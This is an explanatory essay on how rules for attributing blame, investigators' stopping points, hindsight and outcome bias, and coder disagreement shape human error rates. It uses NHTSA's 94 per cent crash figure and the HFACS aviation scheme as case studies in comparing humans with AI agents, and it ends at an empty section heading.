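# How rules for assigning blame shape the human error rates used to judge AI agents

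## How a human error rate is made

A human error rate is the number of events blamed on people divided by the exposure, which is the amount of activity in which such an event could have occurred (miles driven, patients treated, changes made to a live computer system). Companies rely on these rates when they claim that an AI system makes fewer errors than people do. The system is often an AI agent, which takes actions itself, such as driving a car, rather than only giving answers. The company measures how often its agent goes wrong and compares the result with a human baseline, which is measured or estimated human performance.

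The agent's error count can come from the company's logs. Police officers, hospital reviewers and accident investigators produced the human number, usually for purposes unrelated to AI. They had to decide which events to count and which person, machine or condition to attribute each one to. A rule for making that second decision is called an attribution convention. Some conventions are written in coding manuals, and others are only habit.

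### From event to statistic

In an invented case, an operator on a night shift at a chemical plant means to open one valve but opens the one next to it, which has the same handle and no label, and a tank overflows.

A mistake is counted only if somebody notices it. If the tank had been half empty, or if the operator had seen the level rising and shut the valve, the same mistake would have left no trace. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, retell an early demonstration of this from aviation. Investigators in the 1940s had attributed military crashes to pilot error, and the psychologists Fitts and Jones then studied how pilots used their instruments and controls. Pilots misread dials and moved the wrong lever relatively often, but they often caught the slip before it did any harm. A count of crashes leaves out both these slips and the pilots' recoveries from them.

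Next, somebody has to record the overflow. The plant may require a report only for spills above a hundred litres, and the operator may have good reasons to keep quiet about a smaller one. A shift supervisor with an hour to spare or an outside engineer with six months then investigates. Either of them can trace the overflow back to the wrong valve, then to the identical handles, and then to the manager who put off buying labels. At some point the investigator stops, and a clerk enters a code for the cause. If the form has room for only one cause, the clerk must choose between "operator", "equipment" and "procedure".

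Last, a statistician divides by exposure, and the choice of unit can reverse a comparison. Suppose the plant's operators have 12 charged events in a year, over 60,000 valve operations and 3,000 shifts. An AI agent at a sister plant has 40 over 600,000 operations, also in 3,000 shifts. The agent's rate is a third of the operators' rate per operation but more than three times their rate per shift.

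### Shares and rates

Many of the best-known figures on human error are shares of accidents and are not divided by exposure. *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021), a review of six decades of human error research, found that people in safety-critical industries commonly blame human failure for 50 to 90 per cent of accidents, depending on the field. *Hindsight Bias*, a chapter in the second edition of *Behind Human Error* by David Woods and colleagues, reports that the figure is typically over 70 per cent for large complex systems. The usual figure for road crashes is 94 per cent, which Green calls a myth in *Accident Statistics on Driver Error*.

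Each of these figures is the share of accidents that somebody blamed on people, which doesn't measure how often people err. Suppose an old plant and a new plant each perform a million valve operations a year. The old plant has 100 accidents and blames operators for 90 of them. The new plant has 10 and blames operators for 9. Both can report that human error causes 90 per cent of their accidents, yet operators at the old plant err ten times as often, with 90 events per million operations against 9.

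The share can also rise while people perform exactly as before. If a plant has 90 accidents a year from operators and 90 from failing pumps, the human share is 50 per cent. Better pumps that cut the second figure to 10 push the human share up to 90 per cent, though no operator has changed anything. A high share may therefore be a sign of good equipment. To get from a share to a rate, one has to multiply by the number of accidents of every kind and divide by exposure:

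human error rate = human share × (all accidents ÷ exposure)

Read and colleagues remark that people use such figures to justify replacing humans with automation. A share alone cannot justify this, because it doesn't show how often people err per unit of work or how often the machine would err in the same work, including work in which a person would have noticed trouble and prevented it from getting worse.

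### Where investigations stop

The numerator of a human error rate depends heavily on where investigators stop tracing the causes of an accident. The Danish engineer Rasmussen argued in *Event analysis and the problem of causality* that finding these causes after the fact depends on a "pragmatic stop-rule". A chain of causes has no natural end, so the investigator stops where it seems sensible.

Woods and Cook argue that ending an accident investigation at a person usually seems sensible. They say that accidents in complex systems require several small failures at once, each necessary and none sufficient alone, and that many of these failures are present long before the accident. But an investigator working backwards soon reaches someone who was close to the event and could have acted differently. In the wartime crashes, the aircraft was flyable, other pilots had flown the type without trouble,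 and the instruments had shown the correct reading, so the pilot seemed to be the obvious cause. Fitts and Jones looked further back and found that the layout of displays and controls made particular mistakes likely.

Read and colleagues add some mundane reasons why investigations stop early. Written procedures govern front-line work, so an investigator can easily show that a worker departed from them, whereas a manager's decision to leave a post unfilled looks like a reasonable trade-off under a tight budget. Decisions made years earlier may have left no documents. An explanation that ends with one worker is also easier to produce, and it lets the organisation carry on unchanged.

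The human error rate also depends on how coders interpret the word "could". A coder who asks whether a person could possibly have avoided the accident will attribute far more events to people than one who asks whether a person probably would have. Green suspects that transport agencies ask only whether the person could possibly have avoided it, and cites Holden's 2009 study of 27 investigations by the US National Transportation Safety Board, which attributed causation to a human in 26 of them.

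People do make errors, however, and there is a case for reporting them as such. Read and colleagues describe a camp within their own field that keeps the term "human error" because, in its view, nobody can learn from errors without talking about them. They expect the camp that has dropped the term to grow. An article in SHP, a magazine for safety professionals, takes a middle position. It argues that it is wrong to blame either the system or the person automatically, and equally wrong to write "human error" in a report without stating what the error was, whether it was a slip or a deliberate choice, and what influenced it. In the plant, a report that reads "Opened the neighbouring valve by mistake; handles identical" leads directly to a new handle, while "operator error" helps no one. The wartime research also supports this view, since the designers could not have fixed the cockpits without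 knowing which controls pilots confused.

Investigators may also now look beyond individual error. Young, in *The role of human factors in transport accident investigation*, treats errors as the starting point of an inquiry and holds that the major transport investigation bodies work in line with this systems view. This is compatible with Holden's count, because a report can devote a hundred pages to training, design and management and still name a crew member among the causes. A coder who needs one entry for a database will probably choose the crew member.

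Woods and Cook have the stronger argument if the aim is to prevent the next accident. When comparing people with machines, choosing the right depth of inquiry matters less than using the same depth for both. If inquiries into human operators stop at the operator, but inquiries into an AI agent continue to the engineer who configured it or the supervisor who approved its plan, the two counts measure different things. Woods and Cook also caution that researchers can often predict the kind of error people will make in a given job, but their ability to predict the number of errors is "very weak".

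### Judging with the outcome known

Investigators nearly always know the outcome of the event they are investigating. This exposes them to hindsight bias, the tendency to think a known outcome was more foreseeable than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) reports the founding experiments on this bias. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the British campaign against the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the passage. For each of four other groups, the passage ended with a sentence presenting a different one of four possible outcomes as true, so three of these groups received a false outcome. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been.

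Students who knew no outcome put the chance of a British victory at 33.8 per cent on average, compared with 57.2 per cent among those who had read that the British won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across all the passages and groups. In every one, students who had read an outcome rated it more likely than students who knew no outcome did, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The students also weighed the evidence differently. Those who thought the British had won considered it important that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses, while those who thought the British had lost considered this much less important.

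Two further experiments come closer to an investigator's job. Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. They still rated that outcome 9.2 points more likely than people who had not been told it. When he asked 94 students to guess how others who had not known the outcome had answered, the shift was 8.7 points. A reviewer makes roughly the same kind of guess when judging what an operator should have seen coming. Fischhoff wrote that a decision maker's misfortune looks to such a reviewer like "incompetence, folly, or worse".

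Later attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT, a network for open and reproducible research, lists three in the replication atlas that contains its *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. Chen and colleagues, with 890 participants in 2021, repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the outcome and found a medium-sized shift of 0.60 standard deviations. Pinto in 2024 and Seda and colleagues in 2025 reported failed replications. Students guessing at Nepalese history also differ from professionals reviewing a spill, so the 10.8 points should not be used as a correction factor for accident files.

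Outcome bias, a different fault, is the tendency to judge the same decision more harshly when it turned out badly, even when nobody disputes the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, isolated it by telling people the odds. Twenty students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician performs a bypass operation on a man of 55. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched pairs, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good.

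When Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count in judging a decision, seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated decisions higher when they succeeded. In a later experiment, the decisions were bets on a fair roulette wheel, so the gambler could have no private knowledge. Winning still raised the rating by about 10 points on a scale from −30 to 30. The first experiment had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 people, supports its finding that outcomes affect how people rate decisions.

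Baron and Hershey say an outcome can be fair evidence when a reviewer cannot tell what the decision maker knew, because the reviewer may then reasonably take a disaster as a hint that there were warning signs. Real investigators are often in this position, so some of the harshness in accident reports may be sound inference, but nobody can separate that part from the bias by reading the report. Clinical reviewers who knew the outcome have shown the same pattern as the students, and Woods and Cook note that warning people about hindsight bias does not remove it. Because bad outcomes prompt most investigations, both biases tend to raise the number of events blamed on people.

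### Whether coders agree

In 1796 the astronomer Maskelyne dismissed his assistant Kinnebrook because the assistant's observations did not match his own. According to Woods and Cook, another astronomer, Bessel, later looked into the case and found that observers in general differed widely with the clocks and telescopes of the day. Maskelyne had treated a disagreement between two observers as an error by one of them.

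Accident coders disagree too, and a published rate seldom gives any sign of it. Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which independent coders of the same cases agree, beyond what chance would produce. The usual measure for two coders is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders read the same 100 accident files and mark each as human error or not. Both choose "human error" for 84 files and "not" for 4, and they disagree on the other 12, so their observed agreement is 0.88. Each coder chose "human error" 90 times. Two people who did that at random would agree on "human error" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the files and on "not" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so chance alone would give an agreement of 0.82. Kappa adjusts for chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more than chance. Here it is (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82),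 or 0.33. If each coder had used the two labels equally often, chance agreement would have been 0.50, and the same 88 matching files would have given a kappa of 0.76.

Both coders in the example would publish the same human share, 90 per cent, even though they disagree about 12 of the files. Coders who learned the same convention, and who all know how each accident ended, can reach a high kappa and still share the same bias.

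### The distortion factor

The steps from event to statistic fit into one formula. For each group, people or AI agents:

reported rate = true rate × share recorded × share charged

The true rate is the number of events per unit of exposure that a single fixed test, applied to both groups, would count against that group if someone saw everything. The share recorded is the part of those events that enters the files. The share charged is the part of the recorded events that the attribution convention then assigns to the group, while the rest go to equipment, to another party or to nobody. Dividing the agent's reported rate by the human one gives:

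reported ratio = true ratio × distortion factor

distortion factor = (agent's share recorded × agent's share charged) ÷ (human share recorded × human share charged)

A factor below one makes the agent look better than it should compared with people, and a factor above one does the opposite. Suppose operators and agents each open the wrong valve 20 times in 100,000 operations, so the true ratio is 1. The invented figures below show what a reader might see instead.

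| How events are handled | People: recorded, charged | Agent: recorded, charged | Reported rates: people, agent | Distortion factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same practice for both | 50%, 90% | 50%, 90% | 9, 9 | 1 |
| Agent's log captures every event | 50%, 90% | 100%, 90% | 9, 18 | 2 |
| Full log, but most agent events charged to a human supervisor | 50%, 90% | 100%, 30% | 9, 6 | 0.67 |
| Full log, about half of agent events charged to a supervisor | 50%, 90% | 100%, 45% | 9, 9 | 1 |

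When the same practice is applied to humans and agents, the flaws in the human rate cancel out of the comparison, even though each reported rate is less than half the true one. In the last row they cancel only because complete logging happens to offset lenient charging, and a small change in either would stop them cancelling. The third row shows the habit that Woods and Cook describe, applied to automated work. An agent acts, and investigators look no further than a person who was nearby and could have stepped in. If the compilers then add those events to the human total, the human rate goes up as well.

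Biased reviewers can also blame people for events that the fixed test would not count against them. The last term of the formula then becomes the ratio of events blamed on people to events the test would count, and it can exceed one. Hindsight and outcome bias would cancel out in a comparison between people and machines if reviewers were equally hard on both. The founding experiments don't show whether they are, since every decision maker in Baron and Hershey's cases was human.

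Even when the factor is exactly one, the flaws still distort the difference between the human and agent rates. Suppose the true rates per 100,000 operations are 20 for people and 10 for the agent, and that on both sides half of all events are recorded and 90 per cent of those are charged. The reported rates are then 9 and 4.5. Their ratio of one half is correct, but the reported difference is 4.5 when the true difference is 10. A company using these data could report the correct percentage reduction and still undercount the accidents prevented by more than half.

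## The claim that drivers cause 94 per cent of crashes

The 94 per cent figure comes from the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, ran the survey from 2005 to 2007. Congress had asked for it so that engineers could develop and evaluate devices such as lane-departure warnings.

NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008) describes how researchers monitored police and ambulance radio and tried to reach each crash before the scene was cleared, while the evidence was undisturbed and the drivers still remembered what had happened. A crash qualified only if it happened between 6 a.m. and midnight, dispatchers had sent an ambulance, the police were still there when the researchers arrived, and at least one car or other light passenger vehicle needed towing.

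The national estimates are based on 5,470 of these crashes. Statisticians weighted each one by the inverse of its chance of selection. The weights add up to about 2,189,000 crashes, so each investigated crash represents about 400 on average.

### One reason per crash

Researchers treated a crash as a simple chain of events. The critical event was whatever made the collision unavoidable, such as a car drifting over the lane line. The critical reason was the immediate reason for that event and often the last failure in the chain. A researcher normally chose one critical reason for the whole crash and assigned it to a driver, a vehicle or the environment, which included the road and weather. NHTSA acknowledged in 2008 that this choice can be subjective.

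Santokh Singh, a statistician working under contract, published the 94 per cent figure in NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2015).

| Critical reason charged to | Estimated crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 2,046,000 | 94% |
| Vehicles | 44,000 | 2% |
| Environment | 52,000 | 2% |
| Unknown | 47,000 | 2% |

Recognition errors, such as distraction or failing to look properly, accounted for 41 per cent of the crashes attributed to drivers. Decision errors, such as driving too fast for the conditions or misjudging a gap, accounted for another 33 per cent, and performance errors, such as oversteering to correct a skid, for 11 per cent. Falling asleep and other physical failures made up 7 per cent, and other errors the remaining 8 per cent.

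The coding rules favoured attributing crashes to the driver. Under NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey Field Coding Manual* (2008), a researcher could attribute a crash to ice only if the driver had been taking reasonable care. Fog and glare counted only if they came on suddenly. If it had been raining for some time and the driver had not slowed down, the manual pointed the researcher towards "too fast for conditions", which is a driver error. This convention is sensible for people who design warning devices, because it identifies moments when a warning might have helped, but it also keeps the share of crashes attributed to the environment small.

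The vehicle's share is probably too low for a different reason. Researchers inspected vehicles only from the outside, so they could see a bald tyre but not most internal faults. Singh cautioned that the vehicle figures might not represent such faults.

NHTSA published several coded cases. In one, a woman was driving a pickup with less than a millimetre of tread on its rear tyres. While overtaking a minivan in heavy rain, she felt the back slip, lost control and hit a concrete barrier. The researcher listed the tyres as an associated factor but gave "too fast for conditions" as the critical reason. In another case, a driver turned left across the path of a car that she could not see clearly because of headlight glare, and the researcher gave her misjudgement of the gap as the critical reason. The rules did not always assign the critical reason to the driver. When a woman drove past a stop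 sign that leaves had completely covered, the researcher assigned it to the road, although the driver had also been thinking about an appointment.

The lists of associated factors suggest what the single code leaves out. Researchers found deficient tyres or wheels on 526 vehicles in the sample, but attributed only 56 crashes to tyres or wheels. They recorded a road-related factor, most often a wet or slick surface, for 16.3 per cent of vehicles, and a vehicle defect for 6.8 per cent. They did not judge whether any of these factors had contributed to the crash. Tyres or wheels probably contributed to more than 56 crashes but fewer than 526.

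### An invented crash under two rules

Suppose a man is driving at 50 km/h, or about 14 metres a second, towards a junction where a street lamp is broken and a car has stalled across his lane. He first sees the stalled car from 38 metres away, but would have seen it from 45 metres if the lamp had been working. He travels 21 metres in the 1.5 seconds he takes to start braking, and his worn brakes need another 20 metres to stop his car. An attentive driver would have reacted in one second, and good brakes would have stopped his car in 14 metres.

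| What is different | Distance needed | Distance available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41 m | 38 m | Collision |
| Lamp works | 41 m | 45 m | Stops in time |
| Good brakes | 35 m | 38 m | Stops in time |
| Quicker reaction | 34 m | 38 m | Stops in time |

Any one of the three changes would have prevented the crash. But the lamp failed weeks earlier and the brakes wore down over years, while the late reaction came just before the collision became unavoidable. A researcher who can give only one reason will therefore probably record a recognition error and assign it to the driver, and may never learn about the brakes.

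A rule that allows several factors would count the driver, the vehicle and the road. If every crash happened like this one, the one-reason rule would attribute 100 per cent of crashes to drivers and none to vehicles or roads, while the other rule would attribute 100 per cent to each of the three. Some statistics do allow several factors. *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes*, by the legal scholar Smith, mentions an annual British report that has 78 possible factors and lists more than one for some crashes.

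### How the figure became a case for automated vehicles

NHTSA's 2015 fact sheet states that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash" or as an assignment of fault, and the agency's 2008 report contains much the same warning. Several NHTSA officials told Smith that they deliberately avoided any reference to causation. At the time, people were quoting 93 per cent. That number does not appear in the 2008 report, but Smith showed that readers could calculate it from the report's totals.

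The agency was less careful on its own website. Its page on automated vehicles, quoted in the magazine Vice, based their potential to save lives on the "fact" that "94% of serious crashes are due to human error". Streetsblog USA's *The 94% Error* collects other examples. Jack Danielson of NHTSA told a congressional committee in 2017 that human choice and error were behind over 90 per cent of serious crashes, and Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao gave the 94 per cent figure on television in 2018. Ohio's programme for new vehicle technology argued that automated vehicles would eliminate human error.

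These statements described the last failure in a chain as the cause. Some also applied the figure to different crashes. Patrick McKenna, then president of the national association of state transport departments, told a Senate committee that human error was responsible for over 90 per cent of fatal crashes. The survey cannot support that claim, since only 0.8 per cent of the drivers in it died and 48 per cent were unhurt. A Maine resident also sent state legislators a copy of the NHTSA fact sheet and used the 2 per cent for vehicles to argue against safety inspections, although the survey's researchers had never looked inside the vehicles.

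Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency that investigates transport accidents, publicly objected to the figure in January 2022. She wrote that it leads people to believe nothing can be done about crashes, and that it provides cover for the planners, engineers, carmakers and employers who share responsibility. A few days later, in an Associated Press interview carried by Sentinel Colorado, she called the figure misleading and said the Transportation Department should stop using it. According to Automotive Fleet's *Nation’s Top Safety Investigator Calls Out DOT for Misleading Crash Stat* (2022), safety groups had written to the Transportation Secretary a month earlier, asking for overdue safety standards and closer supervision of automated vehicles.

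Later in 2022 NHTSA announced that it was updating its webpage on automated driving. The announcement accompanied a new rule on protecting the occupants of automated vehicles and did not mention the 94 per cent figure.

Specialists have continued to cite the figure. In *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) write that NHTSA attributes 94 per cent of road crashes to driver error. They omit the agency's warning, but soon afterwards caution that the label "human error" tends to hide the underlying causes of failure.

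### Would removing the driver remove the crashes?

The survey is good evidence that driver behaviour plays a part in most crashes, so Vice goes too far in calling the statistic "made up". Older studies found similar results. Smith lists a 1979 American study that found human error to be a definite or probable cause in 90 to 93 per cent of crashes, a 1980 British study that found 95 per cent (including pedestrians' errors), and a 2001 American study that found 99 per cent. Even the Streetsblog article accepts that human error plays a major role in the last critical reason. But the claim that driver behaviour plays a part in most crashes is weaker than it sounds, because a driver could nearly always have done something differently.

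Anyone who concludes that automation would prevent 94 per cent of crashes must also assume that the machine would avoid every error charged to drivers and add no crashes of its own. The survey cannot test either assumption and, like any count of crashes, leaves out the ones that drivers prevented. Suppose drivers in a town have 100 crashes a year, 94 of them charged to drivers, and avoid another 1,000 by reacting well to something unexpected. A machine that prevents all 94 but fails in 5 per cent of those 1,000 situations would have 56 crashes a year (the remaining 6 plus 50 new ones), a reduction of 44 per cent.

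The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, examined the first assumption using the survey's case files. In *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020) sorted the driver-related factors in each crash into five groups: sensing and perceiving, predicting what others will do, planning and deciding, controlling the vehicle, and incapacitation. They assumed that automated vehicles would perceive hazards better than people and would never be drunk, ill or asleep, so they counted a crash as preventable if it involved an incapacitated driver or if perception errors were the only driver-related factors.

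Perception errors alone accounted for 23 per cent of crashes and incapacitation for 10 per cent, about a third in total. The other two-thirds could still happen if designers built self-driving vehicles that took the same risks as people. Planning and deciding errors, such as speeding, were present in 41 per cent of crashes. Even the estimate that self-driving vehicles would prevent a third of crashes is optimistic, because IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) assumes that every vehicle on the road is self-driving, the sensors work perfectly and the systems never malfunction.

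Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a consortium of self-driving companies and researchers, replied that the study was wrong to assume that automated cars could prevent only crashes due to perception errors and incapacitation. Reuters' *Self-driving cars could only prevent a third of US crashes, study shows* (2020) reports the reply, but its headline omits the study's main condition. The consortium had a point, since a company can program a car to obey the speed limit. If designers also eliminated every planning and deciding error, the preventable share could rise to as much as 74 per cent. Mueller and colleagues would probably agree, since they urge designers to put safety ahead of passengers' preferences. Cicchino said in Claims Journal's *Institute Says Self-Driving Cars Could Prevent Only a Third of U.S. Crashes* (2020) that the study was meant to show what would happen if designers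 neglected the other errors.

Much of the gap between 94 and 33 per cent comes from how each figure treats crashes with several causes. People who promise a 94 per cent reduction assume that removing the driver's error always prevents the crash, while Mueller and colleagues assume that removing only one of several driver errors never does. If the man at the dark junction had also been slightly over the speed limit, they would have counted his crash among those that could remain, although a quicker reaction might still have prevented it. The true share depends on how often a single improvement would prevent a crash, which neither figure measures.

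Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found in *Rise of the machines* that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crash involvements per mile than human drivers in the same areas, so one third has not proved to be an upper limit for every automated vehicle. Crashes in which no driver is clearly at fault may be harder to prevent. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Deployment*, Shetty, Tavafoghi and colleagues expect automation to eliminate many crashes caused by impaired, distracted or reckless drivers, but say it is unclear whether it can prevent a significant fraction of the rest.

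Repeating the survey with driverless cars would not give a fair comparison unless NHTSA rewrote the rules. The NHTSA coding manual lists "no driver present" as a critical reason. A researcher who applied that entry literally to a driverless car would never record a driver error, however badly the software drove. The share of crashes attributed to the software would then be zero, even if it made the same kinds of mistake that make up the 94 per cent for people.

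## Pilot error in aviation accident reports

Safety researchers commonly write that human error plays a part in 70 to 80 per cent of aviation accidents, a counterpart to the 94 per cent figure. Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), took this range from estimates in the literature and cited their own 1996 paper for it. They attributed these accidents to human error "at least in part" and warned against treating human error and pilot error as the same thing. A few pages later, however, they linked the unsafe acts of pilots to nearly 80 per cent of all accidents.

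*A Human Error Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (Wiegmann and Shappell, 2001) reported that accidents due "solely" to mechanical failure had declined much faster over 40 years than those due at least in part to human error. This grouping counts accidents with both causes as human error, which can make a large difference to the shares. Suppose that out of 100 accidents, 20 involve only a mechanical failure, 30 only a human error and 50 both. Under this grouping, the human share is 80 per cent and the mechanical share 20 per cent. If accidents with both causes were counted as mechanical instead, the human share would be 30 per cent and the mechanical share 70 per cent.

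### Four levels of failure

Shappell and Wiegmann wanted investigators to look for causes outside the cockpit. They drew on psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which failures by managers and supervisors lie dormant, like holes in slices of cheese, until they combine with a mistake by the crew. They used more than 300 US naval aviation accidents to develop the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which sorts the human causes of an accident into four levels.

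The table applies the scheme to an airliner that crashed into the Potomac River near Washington in January 1982. Shappell and Wiegmann discuss the crash as an example of poor crew pairing. The other entries follow from their definitions.

| Level | What it covers | The Potomac crash |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Errors of skill, decision or perception; violations of rules | The captain continued a take-off in icing conditions with too little thrust (decision error) |
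| Preconditions for unsafe acts | The crew's mental and physical state, coordination and readiness | He rebuffed the first officer, who had said the engine instruments looked abnormal (crew resource mismanagement) |
| Unsafe supervision | Poor oversight or planning, known problems left alone, supervisors' violations | The airline may have paired a domineering captain with a junior co-pilot (planned inappropriate operations) |
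| Organisational influences | Resources, working climate and company procedures | Investigators found problems with training and manning (resource management) |

The third row shows a weakness of working from finished reports. Shappell and Wiegmann concede that the official report did not specifically address crew pairing. A coder limited to the causes in that report would have to leave the row empty, and the database would show no supervisory failure in this crash.

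Wiegmann and Shappell followed that restriction in 2001. They studied 119 accidents involving scheduled US carriers between 1990 and 1996, for which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had listed 319 human causes. An aviation psychologist and a commercial pilot separately assigned each cause to an HFACS category, added no causes of their own, and settled disagreements by discussion. About 60 per cent of the accidents involved at least one skill-based error, such as a missed checklist item, and 16 per cent involved a supervisory or organisational failure. These results can't confirm the 70 to 80 per cent figure, because Wiegmann and Shappell selected only accidents in which the crew was at least partly responsible.

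They offered two explanations for the 16 per cent. Managers may matter less in airline accidents than Reason's model implies, or investigators may rarely identify the part managers played. Researchers cannot tell which is true by coding finished reports.

### Agreement between coders

The psychologist and the pilot reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, which Wiegmann and Shappell called good, though they gave no separate figure for each level. Some disagreement arises because the categories overlap. Shappell and Wiegmann give a classic example of a skill-based error in which a crew was so fixated on a burnt-out warning light that nobody noticed the aircraft descending. They later use a 1972 crash in the Florida Everglades, with the same circumstances, to illustrate poor crew coordination, and they also list task fixation among adverse mental states. A coder who had only one sentence about the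 warning light could reasonably choose any of these three categories.

Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015), in *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, reviewed 14 papers and concluded that most reported acceptable agreement between coders, especially when the coders had more training and kept close to the original scheme. Two of the three reviewers had devised that scheme. Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, objected in a letter to the journal that only six of the papers had specifically examined agreement between coders, and that five of those six had found it inadequate. The sixth used two coders.

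Much of the dispute concerns a US military version of HFACS that adds 147 detailed codes. O'Connor (2008), in *HFACS with an additional level of granularity*, tested it on 123 Navy and Marine Corps aviators who were training as safety officers and had received two hours of practice with the scheme. Each aviator coded one of two real accidents, with 58 coding an aeroplane accident and 65 a helicopter accident.

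To measure agreement on each code, O'Connor divided the variance of the coders' answers by the variance expected from random answers, then subtracted the result from 1. Total agreement scores 1 and an even split scores about 0. He took 0.6 as substantial agreement, which for a yes-or-no code requires about 89 per cent of coders to give the same answer. The averages below weight his result for each category by its number of codes.

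| Level | Average agreement: aeroplane, helicopter | Codes chosen by at least half the aviators | Of these, codes reaching 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | 0.40, 0.58 | 4, 2 | 0 |
| Preconditions | 0.81, 0.81 | 2, 5 | 0 |
| Supervision | 0.54, 0.59 | 1, 2 | 0 |
| Organisational influences | 0.72, 0.76 | 0, 1 | 0 |

Average agreement on preconditions is high largely because many of the codes are ones nobody would consider. If weather, equipment and the crew's physical condition plainly had no role, a coder can reject 35 codes at once. But the aviators did not reach substantial agreement on any code that at least half of them thought applied. O'Connor attributes this partly to overlapping definitions. For example, the official definition of complacency includes "an attitude of overconfidence", but overconfidence also has its own code.

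A single overall kappa can hide poor agreement on the causes of an accident, even though kappa allows for some of the agreement that comes from rejecting factors that clearly did not contribute. In *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system*, O'Connor, Walliser and Philips had 22 officers code an incident from an interview with someone involved. The mean kappa, calculated with a version for multiple coders, was 0.75, and agreement was high on factors that had not contributed. According to Burnham, the three military papers attribute the acceptable overall result to agreement on factors that were easy to reject.

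Shappell replied alongside the letter that users had added the detailed codes, and that little can be inferred from the codes' failure about the 19 broader categories of the current HFACS. One large test supports him. Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, found that 125 safety professionals classified causes reliably, agreeing with one another and with their own earlier answers. However, Ergai and colleagues had recruited them from two-day HFACS training workshops and gave them 95 causes that someone had already picked out, five for each category.

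Results were worse in a more ordinary setting. Olsen, in *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* (2011), asked air traffic controllers and human factors specialists to code the findings of 14 military air traffic incident reports after training from a workbook. Agreement on the broader categories that Shappell defends was similarly low in both groups. Trained coders can probably agree on how to categorise a cause they are given, but they agree much less on which causes an accident had. A human error rate depends on both judgements.

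### The same reports, counted differently

Chris Johnson of the University of Glasgow and Michael Holloway of NASA asked whether accident reports blame operators as often as people say. They recoded major US and Canadian aviation reports from 1996 to 2003 without HFACS or any other ready-made scheme. Each read the reports alone and invented his own categories, and the two then agreed on common terms where they could.

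Johnson and Holloway's *‘Systemic Failures’ and ‘Human Error’ in Canadian TSB Aviation Reports* describes the Canadian half of the work, which covered 27 reports. Canada's Transportation Safety Board lists causes and contributing factors together, so the analysts had to separate them. Analyst J found 53 probable causes and 35 contributory factors, while Analyst M found 44 probable causes and 71 contributory factors. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

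| Measure of human error | Analyst J | Analyst M |
|---|---|---|
| Share of probable causes | 58% | 75% |
| Share of contributory factors | 23% | 27% |
| Share of causes and factors together | 44% | 45% |
| Accidents with human error as a probable cause | 67% | 81% |

The analysts differ by 17 points on probable causes, partly because J used separate labels for air traffic and loading errors. The gap almost disappears when causes and contributory factors are combined. The analysts evidently found about the same amount of human error in the reports but disagreed about which errors to call causes.

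Company management made up about 1 per cent of probable causes but 27 per cent of contributory factors. Johnson and Holloway admitted that this pattern reflected their own judgement as well as the board's, since they seemed predisposed to see human error as the more obvious cause. But they rejected the claims that investigators always blame the operator and usually ignore organisational causes.

Johnson and Holloway, in *A Longitudinal Analysis of the Causal Factors in Major Maritime Accidents*, report that human error made up 37 per cent of the causes and contributory factors in 26 American (NTSB) aviation reports, and organisational problems 48 per cent. With similarly broad groupings, the Canadian figures were 50 and 22 per cent. They attribute the difference to the kinds of accident in each sample, since the Canadian reports covered more private pilots in small aircraft, who do most things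 themselves and have no large organisation behind them.

Johnson and Holloway believe their results cast doubt on earlier claims about human error. This goes too far if they mean the 70 to 80 per cent figure, which is a share of accidents, because their 37 per cent is a share of causes and factors. An accident with one pilot error and three management failures counts fully towards the first measure, but only one of its four factors counts towards the second. Measured as a share of accidents, the figure for the Canadian reports is 67 or 81 per cent, close to the traditional range.

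Johnson and Holloway's 48 per cent for organisations is also hard to compare with the 16 per cent that Wiegmann and Shappell found in NTSB records, because the first is a share of factors and the second is a share of accidents involving crew error. Johnson and Holloway also read major reports, for which investigators probably had more time to examine the airline and its regulator.

### What investigators look for

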